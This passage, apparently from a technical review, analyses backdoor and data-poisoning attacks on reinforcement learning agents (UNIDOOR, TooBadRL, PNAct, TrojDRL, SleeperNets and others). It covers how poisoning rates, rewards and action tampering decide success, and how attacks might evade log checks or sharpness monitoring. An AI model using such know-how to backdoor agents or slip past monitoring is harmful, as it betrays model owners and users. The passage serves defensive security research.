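If the agent takes the target action at a fixed frequency, the number of hits grows only in proportion to the poisoning rate. Raising the rate from 0.4% to 0.8% would double the hits. An increase from 200 to 400 might matter, but one from 0.26 to 0.52 probably would not. Even if the attacker poisoned all million transitions, the expected number of hits would be only 65 in three dimensions and 0.0013 in six. Longer training also increases hits proportionally, provided the agent keeps exploring. A higher poisoning rate also adds misses and can damage the agent's normal performance.

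A looser tolerance increases the number of hits in proportion to the volume it adds. Doubling ε from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles the hits in one dimension, multiplies them by 8 in three dimensions and by 64 in six. In six dimensions, the expected number of hits is still only 0.0003. To expect one hit, the attacker would have to accept actions up to 0.38 from the target, almost a fifth of a motor's full range. The agent might then learn an action that does not do what the attacker wanted. Only the tolerance used to assign rewards during training has this effect.

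In tests on six tasks, Ma and colleagues found that neither the poisoning rate nor the tolerance had much effect on *UNIDOOR*'s results within the ranges they tried. They suspect that a looser tolerance also blurs the link between the trigger and the target action. The tests provide little evidence about the proportional rule, because four of the six tasks have discrete actions and the attack supplied target actions itself.

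A larger reward does not make up for a small number of hits. An average of 0.26 hits with a reward of 100 gives the same expected total as 26 hits with a reward of 1, but that total is an average over many training runs. In 77% of runs there is no hit, so the agent never receives the reward, however large it is. Most of the other runs have exactly one hit. PPO also limits how much the agent learns from a single batch, typically by removing the incentive to raise an action's probability by more than about 20%, so one very large reward does not have the same effect as many ordinary ones spread over training.

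Larger penalties do not solve the problem either, because an agent with continuous actions can switch from one wrong action to another. Once the agent has learned to expect a penalty of c in triggered states, another miss has an advantage of only about −0.00013c at the frequency the table gives for three dimensions.

A larger reward helps when hits occur but are worth too little to outweigh the agent's other incentives. It cannot solve the separate problem of hits being too rare.

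### The link to exploration under sparse rewards

The same difficulty arises in ordinary reinforcement learning when the reward is *sparse*, meaning that the agent rarely receives useful feedback. In MountainCar, the car has to reach the top of a hill, and until it does, no action looks better than another. Ma and colleagues found that a random policy took 7,291 steps on average to get there, compared with 127 for a trained agent. Such a task can have a "cold start", a long period in which performance does not improve. Ma and colleagues cite *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 survey by Pawel Ladosz and colleagues, on this problem.

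A backdoor with a small tolerance adds a sparse-reward task to the agent's main task. It is easier than MountainCar in one respect, because hitting the target takes a single action instead of a long sequence of good ones. But at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, the agent can attempt it on only one step in 250. The victim's training algorithm also controls exploration, and reduces it to suit the main task, possibly long before the agent has found the attacker's target.

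The hit formula does not cover attacks that let the agent learn from misses, much as researchers often add feedback for partial success when rewards are sparse. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, called Daze. When the agent misses, a malicious simulator replaces the agent's moves with random ones for several steps. This usually lowers the agent's return, although the simulator neither sees nor changes the rewards. Daze also worked on tasks with continuous actions, so a low expected number of hits does not prove that an agent is safe.

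Another common solution is to show the learner examples of the right behaviour. Action tampering does this by putting the target action into some of the poisoned records. Without it, the attack success rate of *UNIDOOR* on three simulated robots fell from 88.8% to 42.1%.

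## 2025: action tampering in continuous control, and what happens when it is removed

The drop from 88.8% to 42.1% comes from an experiment in which Ma and colleagues removed the parts of UNIDOOR one at a time. This drop is the main evidence that attacks on agents with continuous actions have to supply the target action. The remaining parts behave differently when one is missing, so interpreting the drop correctly requires some knowledge of the whole attack.

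### Two tasks in one network

Ma and colleagues presented UNIDOOR in January 2025, after testing 38 backdoors and finding that no fixed reward works in every task. They treat the backdoor as a second task that the network learns alongside its intended one, and learning either task can interfere with learning the other.

The attacker therefore tracks both task performance and obedience to the trigger during training. It measures performance from the rewards in finished episodes, and obedience by adding the trigger to some observations and recording the agent's next action. Poisoning begins after a short delay, and the attacker then compares both scores with the progress expected at that stage. If the agent is doing well at its proper task but ignores the trigger, the attacker raises the backdoor reward. Once the agent obeys reliably, the attacker narrows in on a reward between a value that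 was too small and one that was too large.

With one backdoor per agent, UNIDOOR averaged an ASR of 85.0% and a BTP of 0.939 over 13 combinations of task and training algorithm. On Half Cheetah, it had an ASR of 97.0% and a BTP of 0.844, whereas a fixed bonus of 10 had reduced the BTP to 0.311.

### Why the attack replaces only some actions

In every poisoned transition, UNIDOOR inserts the trigger and sets the reward to a positive value if the recorded action is a hit, or to a negative value of the same size if it is a miss. In some of these transitions, it first replaces the recorded action with the target action, adding a little random noise if actions are continuous.

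Ma and colleagues do not alter the other actions because an agent that saw only target actions might not learn which actions are wrong. TrojDRL's strong attacker included penalised actions for the same reason, but it chose those actions as well as the target ones. UNIDOOR penalises whatever the agent currently does when it sees the trigger, which is the behaviour the attacker wants to change.

Ma and colleagues do not state how often they replace the action, but replacing even a small share makes a large difference. At the lowest poisoning rate they tested, a million training steps contain about 15,600 poisoned transitions. Replacing the action in one-tenth of these would produce about 1,560 hits on the target action, even for a robot with six motors that would almost never hit an interior target by chance.

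### Removing one part at a time

Ma and colleagues ran the test on two multi-agent games, three robots simulated in PyBullet, and six tasks from Gym, a standard collection that includes CartPole. The figures give equal weight to tests with one backdoor and tests with several in the same agent.

| Version of the attack | Gym, ASR | Gym, BTP | Multi-agent, ASR | Multi-agent, BTP | PyBullet, ASR | PyBullet, BTP |
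|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.855 | 0.975 | 0.533 | 0.944 | 0.888 | 0.897 |
| Without action tampering | 0.843 | 0.953 | 0.095 | 1.000 | 0.421 | 0.778 |
| Without reward adjustment | 0.402 | 0.986 | 0.029 | 0.994 | 0.011 | 0.986 |
| Without the initial delay | 0.854 | 0.975 | 0.174 | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.944 |
| Without smoothing of the measured scores | 0.862 | 0.963 | 0.266 | 0.977 | 0.892 | 0.810 |

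Action tampering made almost no difference in Gym, where four of the six tasks have discrete actions. If it had no effect in those four, the drop of 1.2 percentage points would amount to 3.6 points in the two continuous tasks, Pendulum and Bipedal Walker. That is still small and, with three training runs per setting, could be chance. Pendulum has only one motor, and all the target actions in both tasks are at the limits of the range, where clipping can make them fairly common. A continuous action space does not by itself make action tampering necessary.

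The multi-agent tasks show the largest relative drop in success rate, from 0.533 to 0.095, but it is hard to interpret. Removing the delay or the smoothing also cut the rate by half or more, although neither supplies target actions. Almost any change seems to disrupt the attack in these games.

The PyBullet result is clearer because the ASR fell to 0.421 without action tampering but stayed near 0.9 without the delay or the smoothing. Removing action tampering also lowered the BTP from 0.897 to 0.778, probably because of the reward adjustment. When the agent keeps missing the target, the attacker keeps raising the backdoor reward, and the larger penalties interfere more with the proper task.

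An ASR of 0.421 is still far higher than one would expect from rare chance hits. It is an average over Reacher, Hopper and Half Cheetah, which have two, three and six motors. The attack may have kept working on Reacher and failed on Half Cheetah, but Ma and colleagues do not report results for each robot.

The experiment also leaves open why action tampering helps. As in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, a falsified record adds a hit and credits the target action with the outcome of the agent's real action. Removing action tampering therefore removes both the extra hits and the better outcomes credited to the target action. The shortage of hits is the likelier explanation here, since UNIDOOR can also offset bad outcomes with a larger reward. Counting the hits in both versions would have settled the question.

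### Why supplying the action is not enough

Without reward adjustment, the ASR on the PyBullet robots fell to 0.011, even though the attack still supplied target actions. This version probably failed because its reward started too low and stayed there. A fixed reward can still work. Ma and colleagues also tested TrojDRL's rule of +1 and −1 on the same robots, apparently with the rest of the attack unchanged. Averaged in the same way, its ASR was 0.974 and its BTP was 0.720. Compared with that rule, adjustment mainly improved normal performance on these robots, at a slightly lower ASR.

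It contributed more in the multi-agent games, where TrojDRL's rule had an average ASR of only about 0.04 and a bonus of 10 reached about 0.18, compared with 0.533 for the complete attack.

UNIDOOR sometimes failed even with all its parts in place. In WorldCom, one of the multi-agent games, it had an ASR of 97.6% against agents trained with DDPG when it planted one backdoor at a time. When it planted the same two backdoors in one agent, the ASR was 4.9%. The two backdoors had to share the number of poisoned transitions previously used for one, but halving the examples for each seems too small a change to explain the whole drop. The backdoors probably also interfered with each other.

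Agents that had finished training were also harder to attack. On Bipedal Walker, the ASR with a single backdoor averaged 33.3%, and the harmonic mean of ASR and BTP averaged 0.333. These figures are consistent with two complete successes and four complete failures in six runs.

Ma and colleagues report that, with several backdoors, attacking trained agents raised the attack success rate by 1.1 percentage points. But they compared results on six Gym tasks with an average over all 13 combinations, including the difficult multi-agent games. On the same six tasks, the rate fell from 84.0% to 68.8%. With a single backdoor, it fell from 87.0% to 74.5%.

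### How the tolerance threshold affects training

UNIDOOR's tolerance threshold affects the final score. It also determines which recorded actions earn the backdoor reward and which count as obedience when the attacker adjusts that reward.

Suppose the target is a torque of 1.00 and the agent has learned to output 0.92 when the trigger appears. At a threshold of 0.05, this action earns a penalty, and training keeps pushing the agent towards 1.00. At a threshold of 0.1, it earns the same reward as an exact hit, so the agent has no incentive to get closer. The attacker also measures a high success rate and stops raising the reward. If training ends there, this agent has an ASR of 100% when scored at 0.1 and 0% when scored at 0.05.

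A looser threshold therefore makes hits more common but teaches the agent the target action less precisely. These effects can cancel out, which may be why the combined score did not rise steadily when Ma and colleagues loosened the threshold. They ran this test in Gym, where the threshold affects only two of the six tasks, so a gain of six points in both would raise the average by two. Training agents at several thresholds and scoring them all at the same one would separate the threshold's effect on training from its effect on scoring.

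The threshold applies to the replaced actions too. If the noise on each motor can be as large as the threshold, every replaced action is a hit when there is only one motor, but with the four motors of Bipedal Walker only about 31% lie within the permitted distance, because the errors add up. The attack would penalise the other 69%, although they are almost exactly the target action. This may partly explain why Ma and colleagues found that more noise made the attack less effective.

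### How much data UNIDOOR alters

The poisoning rates tested for UNIDOOR, from 1.6% to 6.25%, apply after the initial delay, so the rates over the whole of training are slightly lower. The paper does not say which rate it used in its main experiments, but it describes the differences across this range as minor.

| Attack or study | Poisoning rate | Altered transitions per million |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL, lowest rates | 0.002% to 0.003% | 20 to 30 |
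| TrojDRL | 0.025% | 250 |
| SleeperNets, budgets in the main tests | 0.005% to 0.5% | 50 to 5,000 |
| *Angel or Demon*, cap | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| UNIDOOR, range tested | 1.6% to 6.25% | 15,600 to 62,500 |
| Inception attack, main comparison | 0.1% to 10% | 1,000 to 100,000 |

Even UNIDOOR's lowest poisoning rate is about four times the cap in *Angel or Demon* and about 60 times the rate in TrojDRL. The removal experiment therefore does not show how much action tampering helps an attacker limited to a poisoning rate of a few tenths of a percent. The stable results at different rates don't show this either, because they come from Gym, where the attack hardly needed action tampering.

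The poisoning rates may also understate the interference. If the attacker measures obedience in steps that it does not otherwise poison, the agent sees the trigger more often than the poisoning rate suggests. The rates are also difficult to compare with the 0.3% budget of Dai and colleagues, which counts whole trajectories in a stored dataset. The equivalent share of transitions depends on how many steps they alter in each trajectory.

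### Overriding the action before it happens

*TooBadRL*, which shares two authors with UNIDOOR, replaces the action before the simulator carries it out. The agent sees the trigger and chooses an action, but at regular intervals the attack sends the target action instead. The robot performs that action, and the agent learns from its actual consequences.

A hit earns a large reward, such as the highest the agent received before poisoning began, while a miss keeps its ordinary reward. When actions have their true consequences and the reward is this size, the attack should work only if one wrong action barely reduces the agent's later rewards. That is plausible for a walking robot that receives a wrong torque for a single time step.

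The attack waits until the agent's normal performance has stopped improving. In tests with fixed delays, both scores came close to their best values in most tasks only when the attack started at least 40% to 50% of the way through training. Starting this late would seriously hinder an attacker who depends on the agent's exploration, but it matters less to one who supplies the actions.

The poisoning rate changes during training. If the agent obeys less than half the time, the attack shortens the interval between poisoned steps. If it never obeys, each adjustment doubles the rate. If the agent obeys often enough but its normal performance is poor, the attack lengthens the interval. The method sets no upper limit on the rate, so its results do not show how well the attack would work with one.

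The researchers ran both attacks on five continuous tasks. The following results are for PPO agents, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | ASR, TooBadRL | ASR, UNIDOOR | Normal performance, TooBadRL | Normal performance, UNIDOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 89.9% | 87.6% | 0.937 | 0.933 |
| Bipedal Walker | 94.8% | 88.2% | 0.894 | 0.942 |
| Reacher | 91.8% | 92.8% | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Hopper | 98.3% | 61.3% | 0.941 | 0.793 |
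| Half Cheetah | 89.4% | 90.2% | 0.824 | 0.817 |

TooBadRL did much better than UNIDOOR on Hopper and about as well elsewhere. Both attacks change actions, so the comparison cannot show how much action tampering contributes, and the researchers did not test a version without it. The gap on Hopper may also exaggerate TooBadRL's advantage, because Ma and colleagues had measured an attack success rate of 84.6% for UNIDOOR with a single backdoor on that robot.

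Some of the paper's summary figures overstate its results. Its introduction gives attack success rates (ASRs) of 99.9% on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part arm, and 98.0% on Bipedal Walker. Both numbers match harmonic means of attack success and normal performance from smaller tests. In the main comparison, the ASR was 94.8% on both tasks. For Half Cheetah, the paper gives an average ASR of 82.9% over three training algorithms, but the three results average 73.2%.

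### Writing in an action for every step

*PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacks safe reinforcement learning, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward and the agent must keep its total cost below a limit. In the experiments, three simulated robots have to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, and the cost limit is 25. The trigger is a particular arrangement of five vases, and the attack is meant to make an agent that sees it head for the goal without avoiding the hazards.

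The unsafe move depends on where the robot is, so no single target action would achieve this. The attacker instead trains two reference agents, a safe one and one that only maximizes reward. Both propose an action at every step. In an episode with the trigger, the victim learns to imitate the unsafe agent's action and avoid the safe agent's, and in a normal episode it learns the reverse. The simulator still carries out the victim's own action, but the training record contains the two proposed actions.

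The attacker sets the action recorded in every example, as with labels in poisoned image data, so how often the agent would choose the unsafe action by itself does not matter. In the main tests, 4% to 20% of episodes contained the trigger, but the attacker controlled more of the data than that, because it also chose the recorded actions in all the normal episodes.

Guo and colleagues tested 45 combinations of robot, safe training method and trigger frequency. An attack counted as effective if the trigger raised the average cost above the limit. It counted as stealthy if the trigger did not reduce the reward and the cost without the trigger stayed within the limit. The attack was both effective and stealthy in 40 combinations. The five failures all occurred when only one episode in 20 or 25 contained the trigger, which shows that an attacker who supplies every action can still have too few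 triggered examples.

Attacks that meet the pass mark can differ widely in effect. In one successful test with the car, the trigger raised the average cost from 18.8 to 49.4. In another successful test, with the four-legged robot, the average rose only from 21.7 to 25.3. If the spreads reported for the robot's two averages, about 72 and 31, are standard deviations, an increase that small over 100 episodes could easily be chance.

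### Whether the gain is worth the access and the traces

Rathbun and colleagues had objected that changing actions requires more access and makes an attack easier to detect. Whether it requires more access depends on the attacker's position. Ma and colleagues describe four possible attackers: the company that supplies the agent, an employee, a contractor who trains it, and someone who downloads a trained agent and uploads a backdoored copy. All four can already rewrite stored transitions, so changing the action as well requires no further access. (The paper assumes that the contractor doesn't know the training algorithm, which is hard to believe of someone hired to do the training.)

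The objection is stronger when the attacker controls only the simulator. That attacker can change observations and rewards, and could make the robot move differently, but the victim's software still records the action the agent chose. The relevant comparison is therefore UNIDOOR without action tampering.

The other two attacks need extensive access in any case. Guo and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the training and rewrites its objective. TooBadRL supposedly works without knowledge of the network's structure, but it tunes the trigger by calculating how the network's output changes with its input, which requires access to the network. Vyas and colleagues' more basic complaint, that attacks during training assume full access to the training process, applies to both.

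*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes existing attacks that edit stored data as often ineffective or easily exposed. In UNIDOOR's experiments, however, some of the CartPole triggers were more visible than the changed actions. They set a speed reading to 100 or −100, which even a crude check of the observations would catch.

Even with a subtler trigger, the actions could reveal the attack. Suppose the owner keeps a separate log of executed actions and compares 1,000 random entries with the training record. If the attacker poisons 1.6% of transitions and falsifies the action in half of them, the owner has a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one mismatch. At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, the chance is still about 86%. This check would not detect TooBadRL, but a comparison with the actions the agent had chosen would.

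Even without a log, action tampering is easiest to notice when the agent rarely takes the target action, which is also when an attacker most needs to tamper. An agent with six motors almost never sets all of them close to one particular interior value, so several hundred records clustered around that point would stand out despite the added noise. A target at the limits of the range is easier to hide because clipping can send many ordinary actions there too.

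## 2026: four attacks compared under one poisoning cap

The success rates of these attacks are hard to compare because each team chose its own poisoning rate, rewards and triggers. In *Angel or Demon*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ma and colleagues ran TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR on the same tasks and let each alter at most 0.4% of transitions. They mainly wanted to know whether common techniques for preserving plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning, make an agent easier or harder to backdoor.

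The main experiment combined 47 backdoors, four attacks, eight training settings, three random seeds and two attack stages, for a total of 9,024 cases. At one stage, the attacker poisons the data while the agent's provider trains it from scratch. At the other, the attacker downloads a finished agent, trains it further on poisoned data and republishes it. All agents learned with PPO.

| Task family | Tasks | Actions | Backdoors |
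|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar, Pendulum | Continuous only in Pendulum | 26 |
| Physics control | Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker | Continuous only in Bipedal Walker | 12 |
| Robotic | Hopper, Reacher, Half Cheetah | Continuous | 9 |

Only 19 of the 47 backdoors have a continuous target action, and all 19 targets lie at the limits of the range, such as full torque on every motor. The experiment therefore did not test targets between those limits, where chance hits are rarest.

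### A cap without a stated reason

Ma and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.4%. They say only that altering a small share of the transitions, for example less than 1%, is enough to plant a backdoor. The figure may be rounded from 0.39%, the rate that results from altering one transition in every 256. Their 2025 tests of UNIDOOR used intervals of 16, 32, 48 and 64 steps, so 256 would be a natural extension, but this is a guess.

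They also don't give the poisoning rates the attacks actually reached under the cap or the length of training, so the number of altered transitions is unknown, and it may matter more than their share. If training a finished agent further took fewer steps than training a new one, the same cap would have allowed fewer alterations.

Ma and colleagues also give no reason for setting the tolerance threshold at 0.1 for Bipedal Walker and 0.05 for the other tasks. If all motors are off by the same amount, an action counts as a hit when each error is at most 0.05 on Bipedal Walker, which has four motors, and about 0.02 on Half Cheetah, which has six. Some of the difference in ASR between these two tasks may therefore come from the scoring.

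### What the common rules equalise and what they hide

All four attacks had the same cap, tolerances, triggers and target actions. Ma and colleagues also added action tampering to every attack, to make up for rare target actions. So a difference in success between two attacks is more likely to come from how they set rewards and choose which transitions to poison.

The drawback is that the comparison did not test the attacks as their inventors designed them. SleeperNets originally did not alter actions, and its published results used the best of six reward settings for each task. Here it had to use the same setting for every task, with a reward constant of 5 and half of the future return subtracted. That setting may have suited some tasks poorly, since the attack's success in the motorway-merging test had depended heavily on the constant.

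The comparison used BadRL without its tuned trigger, which had been essential at the lowest poisoning rate on Breakout. Of the four attacks, UNIDOOR is closest to its original form, because Ma and colleagues had included action tampering in its 2025 design. They had tested it at higher poisoning rates, however.

The comparison cannot show how much action tampering contributes, because every version of every attack used it. Ma and colleagues also do not state how often they replaced an action. The best evidence of its contribution is still the 2025 experiment in which they removed action tampering from UNIDOOR. That experiment covered only agents poisoned during their original training, so nobody has measured what action tampering adds when the attacker starts with an already trained agent.

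### Trained agents are much harder to attack

The following averages cover all four attacks, without any of the techniques for preserving plasticity.

| Task family | ASR, poisoned from the start | ASR, trained agent | BTP, poisoned from the start | BTP, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 0.698 | 0.736 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Physics control | 0.608 | 0.234 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| Robotic | 0.595 | 0.178 | 0.867 | 0.745 |

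In the classic tasks, a trained agent was as easy to backdoor as a new one. However, these figures overstate the attacks' effect, because three of the four tasks offer only two or three actions, so an unpoisoned agent would often take the target action anyway. Ma and colleagues do not report how often an unpoisoned agent does this in any of the nine tasks.

On the robots, the average ASR in trained agents was only 0.178, even though every attack supplied target actions. ASR also varied widely between the attacks.

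| Attack | Robots, poisoned from the start | Robots, trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 0.974 | 0.344 |
| UNIDOOR | 0.888 | 0.264 |
| SleeperNets | 0.493 | 0.099 |
| BadRL | 0.025 | 0.005 |

BadRL failed at both stages, probably because it gives a very small reward for a hit. This shows that putting the target action into the record is not enough. TrojDRL had the highest ASR on the robots at both stages.

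Even TrojDRL's 0.344 looks weaker when the results are broken down by robot. On Hopper, the attack reached an ASR of 0.785, but the agent's BTP fell to 0.023, so it could hardly move forward. The ASR was 0.034 on Reacher and 0.000 on Half Cheetah. UNIDOOR reached an ASR of 0.433 on Reacher with a BTP of 0.935, the only result among the twelve combinations of attack and robot that comes close to a usable hidden backdoor.

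BadRL's results probably show a similar split across the physics tasks. Its ASR in trained agents averaged 0.277, with a standard deviation of 0.271. This fits an attack that succeeds in about 55% of triggered states on Lunar Lander, which has four discrete actions, and almost never on Bipedal Walker.

Ma and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the network's prior training. Its weights are already fitted to the proper task, so the backdoor has to displace some of what it has learned, whereas an untrained network can learn both together.

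### Doubts about the baseline figures

The robot baselines for agents poisoned from the start may not come from runs under the 0.4% cap. For TrojDRL, BadRL and UNIDOOR, the ASR and BTP match the averages of the robot results that Ma and colleagues published in 2025 to three decimal places. Six matching figures are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the team probably reused the older runs. The 2025 paper reports only poisoning rates of 1.6% or more.

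If the older runs used such rates, the ASRs of 0.595 and 0.178 come from different poisoning rates as well as different stages of training. The stage still seems to matter most. The ASR of SleeperNets, which was not part of the 2025 comparison, fell by four-fifths. TrojDRL also kept an ASR of at least 0.859 on new robot agents with each of the seven techniques, and those runs cannot come from the older paper.

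The results for the trained robots are also inconsistent. The published averages for SleeperNets and UNIDOOR match the separate results for Hopper, Reacher and Half Cheetah, but those for TrojDRL and BadRL do not. TrojDRL's three results average 0.273 instead of 0.344, and BadRL's BTP averages 0.488 instead of 0.833. If the separate results are correct, the overall baseline would be an ASR of 0.159 and a BTP of 0.592. This hardly changes the conclusion that trained robots are difficult to attack, but it affects how much the techniques appear to help.

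### Seven techniques for keeping a network able to learn

A network that trains for a long time on changing data gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. Developers have several ways of preventing this, and Ma and colleagues tested seven of them:

- Shrink & Perturb makes all weights slightly smaller at each update and adds a little of a randomly initialised network.
- Weight clipping keeps every weight within a fixed range.
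- Spectral normalisation limits how strongly a layer can amplify a change in its input.
- Weight decay penalises large weights.
- Layer normalisation rescales the signals within each layer to a common range.
- ReDo periodically resets the neurons that are least active.
- Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) steers training towards weights at which small changes do little harm.

None of the seven techniques changed the performance of unpoisoned agents much. The average BTP was between 0.977 and 0.991 with them and 0.989 without. They also had little effect on the ASR in agents poisoned from the start. The largest change was a relative drop of about 9%, from layer normalisation.

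The effects were larger in trained agents.

| Technique | ASR, classic | ASR, physics | ASR, robotic | BTP, robotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.736 | 0.234 | 0.178 | 0.745 |
| Shrink & Perturb | 0.726 | 0.195 | 0.108 | 0.516 |
| Weight clipping | 0.604 | 0.276 | 0.096 | 0.544 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.631 | 0.243 | 0.157 | 0.565 |
| Weight decay | 0.720 | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.611 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.125 | 0.568 |
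| ReDo | 0.736 | 0.213 | 0.152 | 0.605 |
| SAM | 0.684 | 0.295 | 0.326 | 0.814 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that SAM makes backdoors more dangerous and that the other six techniques mitigate them. Averaged over the nine tasks, each of the six lowers the ASR, but the reduction ranges from about 2% for weight decay to 17% for weight clipping. In their lay summary, they more modestly describe most of the techniques as "a slight shield".

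On the robots, the techniques also seem to make the attacks more conspicuous, since the BTP drops from 0.745 to between 0.516 and 0.611. Against the alternative baseline of 0.592, most of this effect would disappear, along with nearly all of the reduction in ASR from spectral normalisation and ReDo, but SAM's increase would remain.

Additional tests with UNIDOOR in two multi-agent games did not fit the general pattern. Layer normalisation helped most when agents were poisoned from the start of training. With the MADDPG training algorithm, it reduced the ASR from 0.654 to 0.007 in the pursuit game and from 0.497 to 0.104 in the other. It made almost no difference when agents were already trained before the poisoning began. The protection a technique offers, and the stage at which it helps, therefore depend on the task and the training algorithm.

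### Why most of the techniques weaken a backdoor

Ma and colleagues found that backdoor training makes a small number of weights unusually large. Weight clipping reduces these weights. Clipping has a larger effect in a trained agent because the weights have grown and more of them exceed the limit. ReDo can have a similar effect by accident, because the neurons that serve the backdoor may be nearly idle during the proper task.

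Spectral normalisation, layer normalisation and weight decay seem to work differently, by making the network represent a triggered state more like an ordinary one. Without them, learning the backdoor changes the weights in a direction unrelated to the proper task. In a typical example with 64 states, spectral normalisation made the weight changes for the backdoor and the proper task point in almost the same direction, so each task interfered with the other.

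These explanations are plausible, but the protection depends on the attacker leaving the technique in place. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that someone who downloads an agent and trains it further can switch off weight clipping or ReDo. They consider spectral and layer normalisation harder to remove, because the agent would probably stop working properly without them.

### Why sharpness-aware minimisation helps the attacker

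Training minimises the *loss*, a number that measures how far the network is from what the algorithm wants. The loss is *sharp* if a small change in the weights makes it rise steeply. An ordinary update moves the weights against the gradient g, the direction in which the loss increases fastest. SAM first takes a trial step of length ρ in the direction of g, calculates the gradient there and then applies that gradient to the original weights. This is approximately equal to replacing g with

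g + ρHg ÷ ‖g‖

where H describes the curvature of the loss in every direction and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The extra term is large in directions where the loss curves strongly. A few transitions with large rewards for an unusual action create such a direction, so SAM magnifies their influence on the weights.

Ma and colleagues also derive this mathematically. They assume that all poisoned examples push the weights in one direction, that this direction has its own positive curvature λ, and that the gradient of the current batch includes a part r from ordinary data at right angles to it. Compared with ordinary training, SAM then multiplies the influence of a poisoned example in the backdoor direction by

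1 + ρλ‖r‖² ÷ ‖g‖³

Suppose ρ is 0.01, ‖g‖ is 1 and ‖r‖² is 0.9. With a curvature of 1, the factor is 1.009, a negligible increase. With a curvature of 100, it is 1.9, so each poisoned example has nearly twice its usual influence.

The derivation covers a single update and does not predict the final ASR. It applies to both new and trained agents, yet SAM raised the average ASR of new robot agents only from 0.595 to 0.602. In the classic tasks, SAM lowered the ASR of trained agents. Ma and colleagues suggest that learning the backdoor faster matters most when the network has little flexibility left, which would fit the robot results.

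On trained robots, SAM raised the average ASR from 0.178 to 0.326. Nearly three-quarters of this increase comes from TrojDRL, whose ASR rose from 0.344 to 0.778. UNIDOOR's rose from 0.264 to 0.384, while SleeperNets' fell slightly, from 0.099 to 0.082. The finding is therefore strongest for one attack on one family of tasks, although the tests in multi-agent games support it. There, SAM raised UNIDOOR's ASR in trained agents in all four combinations of game and algorithm, twice from about zero to around 0.2.

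Combining SAM with other techniques increased the ASR further. In another 5,640 cases covering five combinations, SAM with weight clipping and spectral normalisation gave the strongest result on trained robots, with an ASR of 0.418 and a BTP of 0.915. Both added techniques had lowered the ASR when used alone, but Ma and colleagues suggest that they free up space in the network, which SAM then helps the backdoor to occupy. In the physics tasks, the same combination barely changed the ASR, from 0.234 to 0.237.

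### When a "mitigating" technique raises the success rate

Ma and colleagues tested whether their conclusions depended on particular settings by varying three of the techniques while attacking trained agents with TrojDRL in the physics tasks. Without any technique, the attack had an ASR of 0.184 and a BTP of 1.000. The results for weight clipping follow.

| Largest weight allowed | ASR | BTP |
|---|---|---|
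| 0.1 | 0.281 | 0.909 |
| 0.2 | 0.311 | 0.832 |
| 0.3 | 0.238 | 0.897 |
| 0.4 | 0.249 | 0.881 |
| 0.5 | 0.248 | 0.892 |

The ASR is higher than the baseline at every setting. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this but conclude that weight clipping reliably mitigates backdoors, because the BTP falls. They consider an attack that damages normal performance a partial failure, since the damage may reveal the attack.

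This is a weak argument for calling clipping protective. The agent responds to the trigger more often and does its intended task worse, so its owner is worse off unless they notice the loss of performance and reject the agent. The harmonic mean of ASR and BTP, which the same team treated as the most important score in 2025, is also better for the attacker with clipping. Calculated from the averages, it is 0.31 without clipping and between 0.38 and 0.45 with it.

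We also cannot conclude from these figures that clipping helps attackers, because the differences could be chance. The standard deviation is 0.101 for the baseline and up to 0.139 with clipping. The results for all four attacks in the physics tasks are similarly mixed. With clipping, UNIDOOR's ASR rose from 0.326 to 0.439, while SleeperNets' fell. The average ASR clearly fell only in the classic and robotic tasks.

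In the main results, weight clipping slightly raises BadRL's ASR in the physics tasks, from 0.277 to 0.292. A separate test reports a drop to 0.202, but its ASR and BTP figures for clipping, including the standard deviations, are the same as those for Shrink & Perturb in the main results. The row is probably a copying error, which also undermines the conclusion Ma and colleagues drew from it, that a tuned trigger makes BadRL less sensitive to clipping.

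### Sharpness as a possible warning sign

Backdoor training makes the sharpness of the loss fluctuate far more than ordinary training does. Ma and colleagues estimated sharpness from the strongest curvature of the loss and found that the range between its highest and lowest values was 635% larger with poisoning. The range of the average weight size was 99% larger, and that of the effective rank, a measure of how many independent patterns a layer uses, was 19% larger.

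They propose that a defender could monitor the sharpness during training and investigate sudden jumps or drops. They did not build or test such a detector, so they give no threshold, detection rate or false-alarm count. An alarm based on a range would also be unreliable, because a single extreme value can widen the range.

A fixed sharpness threshold would be hard to find because the scale differs so much between tasks. Sharpness ranged from about −1.7 to 2.7 for one backdoor on Hopper, and from about −25,800 to 36,400 for one on Half Cheetah. An owner would first have to learn what is normal for each task. Ma and colleagues add that other events in training may also cause abnormal values and that little is known about them.

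SAM reduced the sharpness caused by backdoor attacks to 2.11% on average, so the technique that most helped the attacks on trained robots also suppresses the proposed warning sign. Also, only someone with access to the training process can monitor sharpness. The provider could do so while training a new agent, but a user who downloads an agent that an attacker has trained further cannot.

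## 2022 to 2026: poisoned datasets and untrusted simulators

The attacks compared under the 0.4% cap all alter an agent's experience while it trains. Attackers who instead supply the dataset an agent learns from, or the simulator it trains in, face different limits.

### Writing the action into a dataset

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed dataset of transitions that other agents or people have collected, without trying any actions itself. Developers use this method where trial and error would be slow or dangerous, and many download their datasets. An attacker who supplies some of the records can write any action into them, so the attack no longer depends on how often the agent would choose that action.

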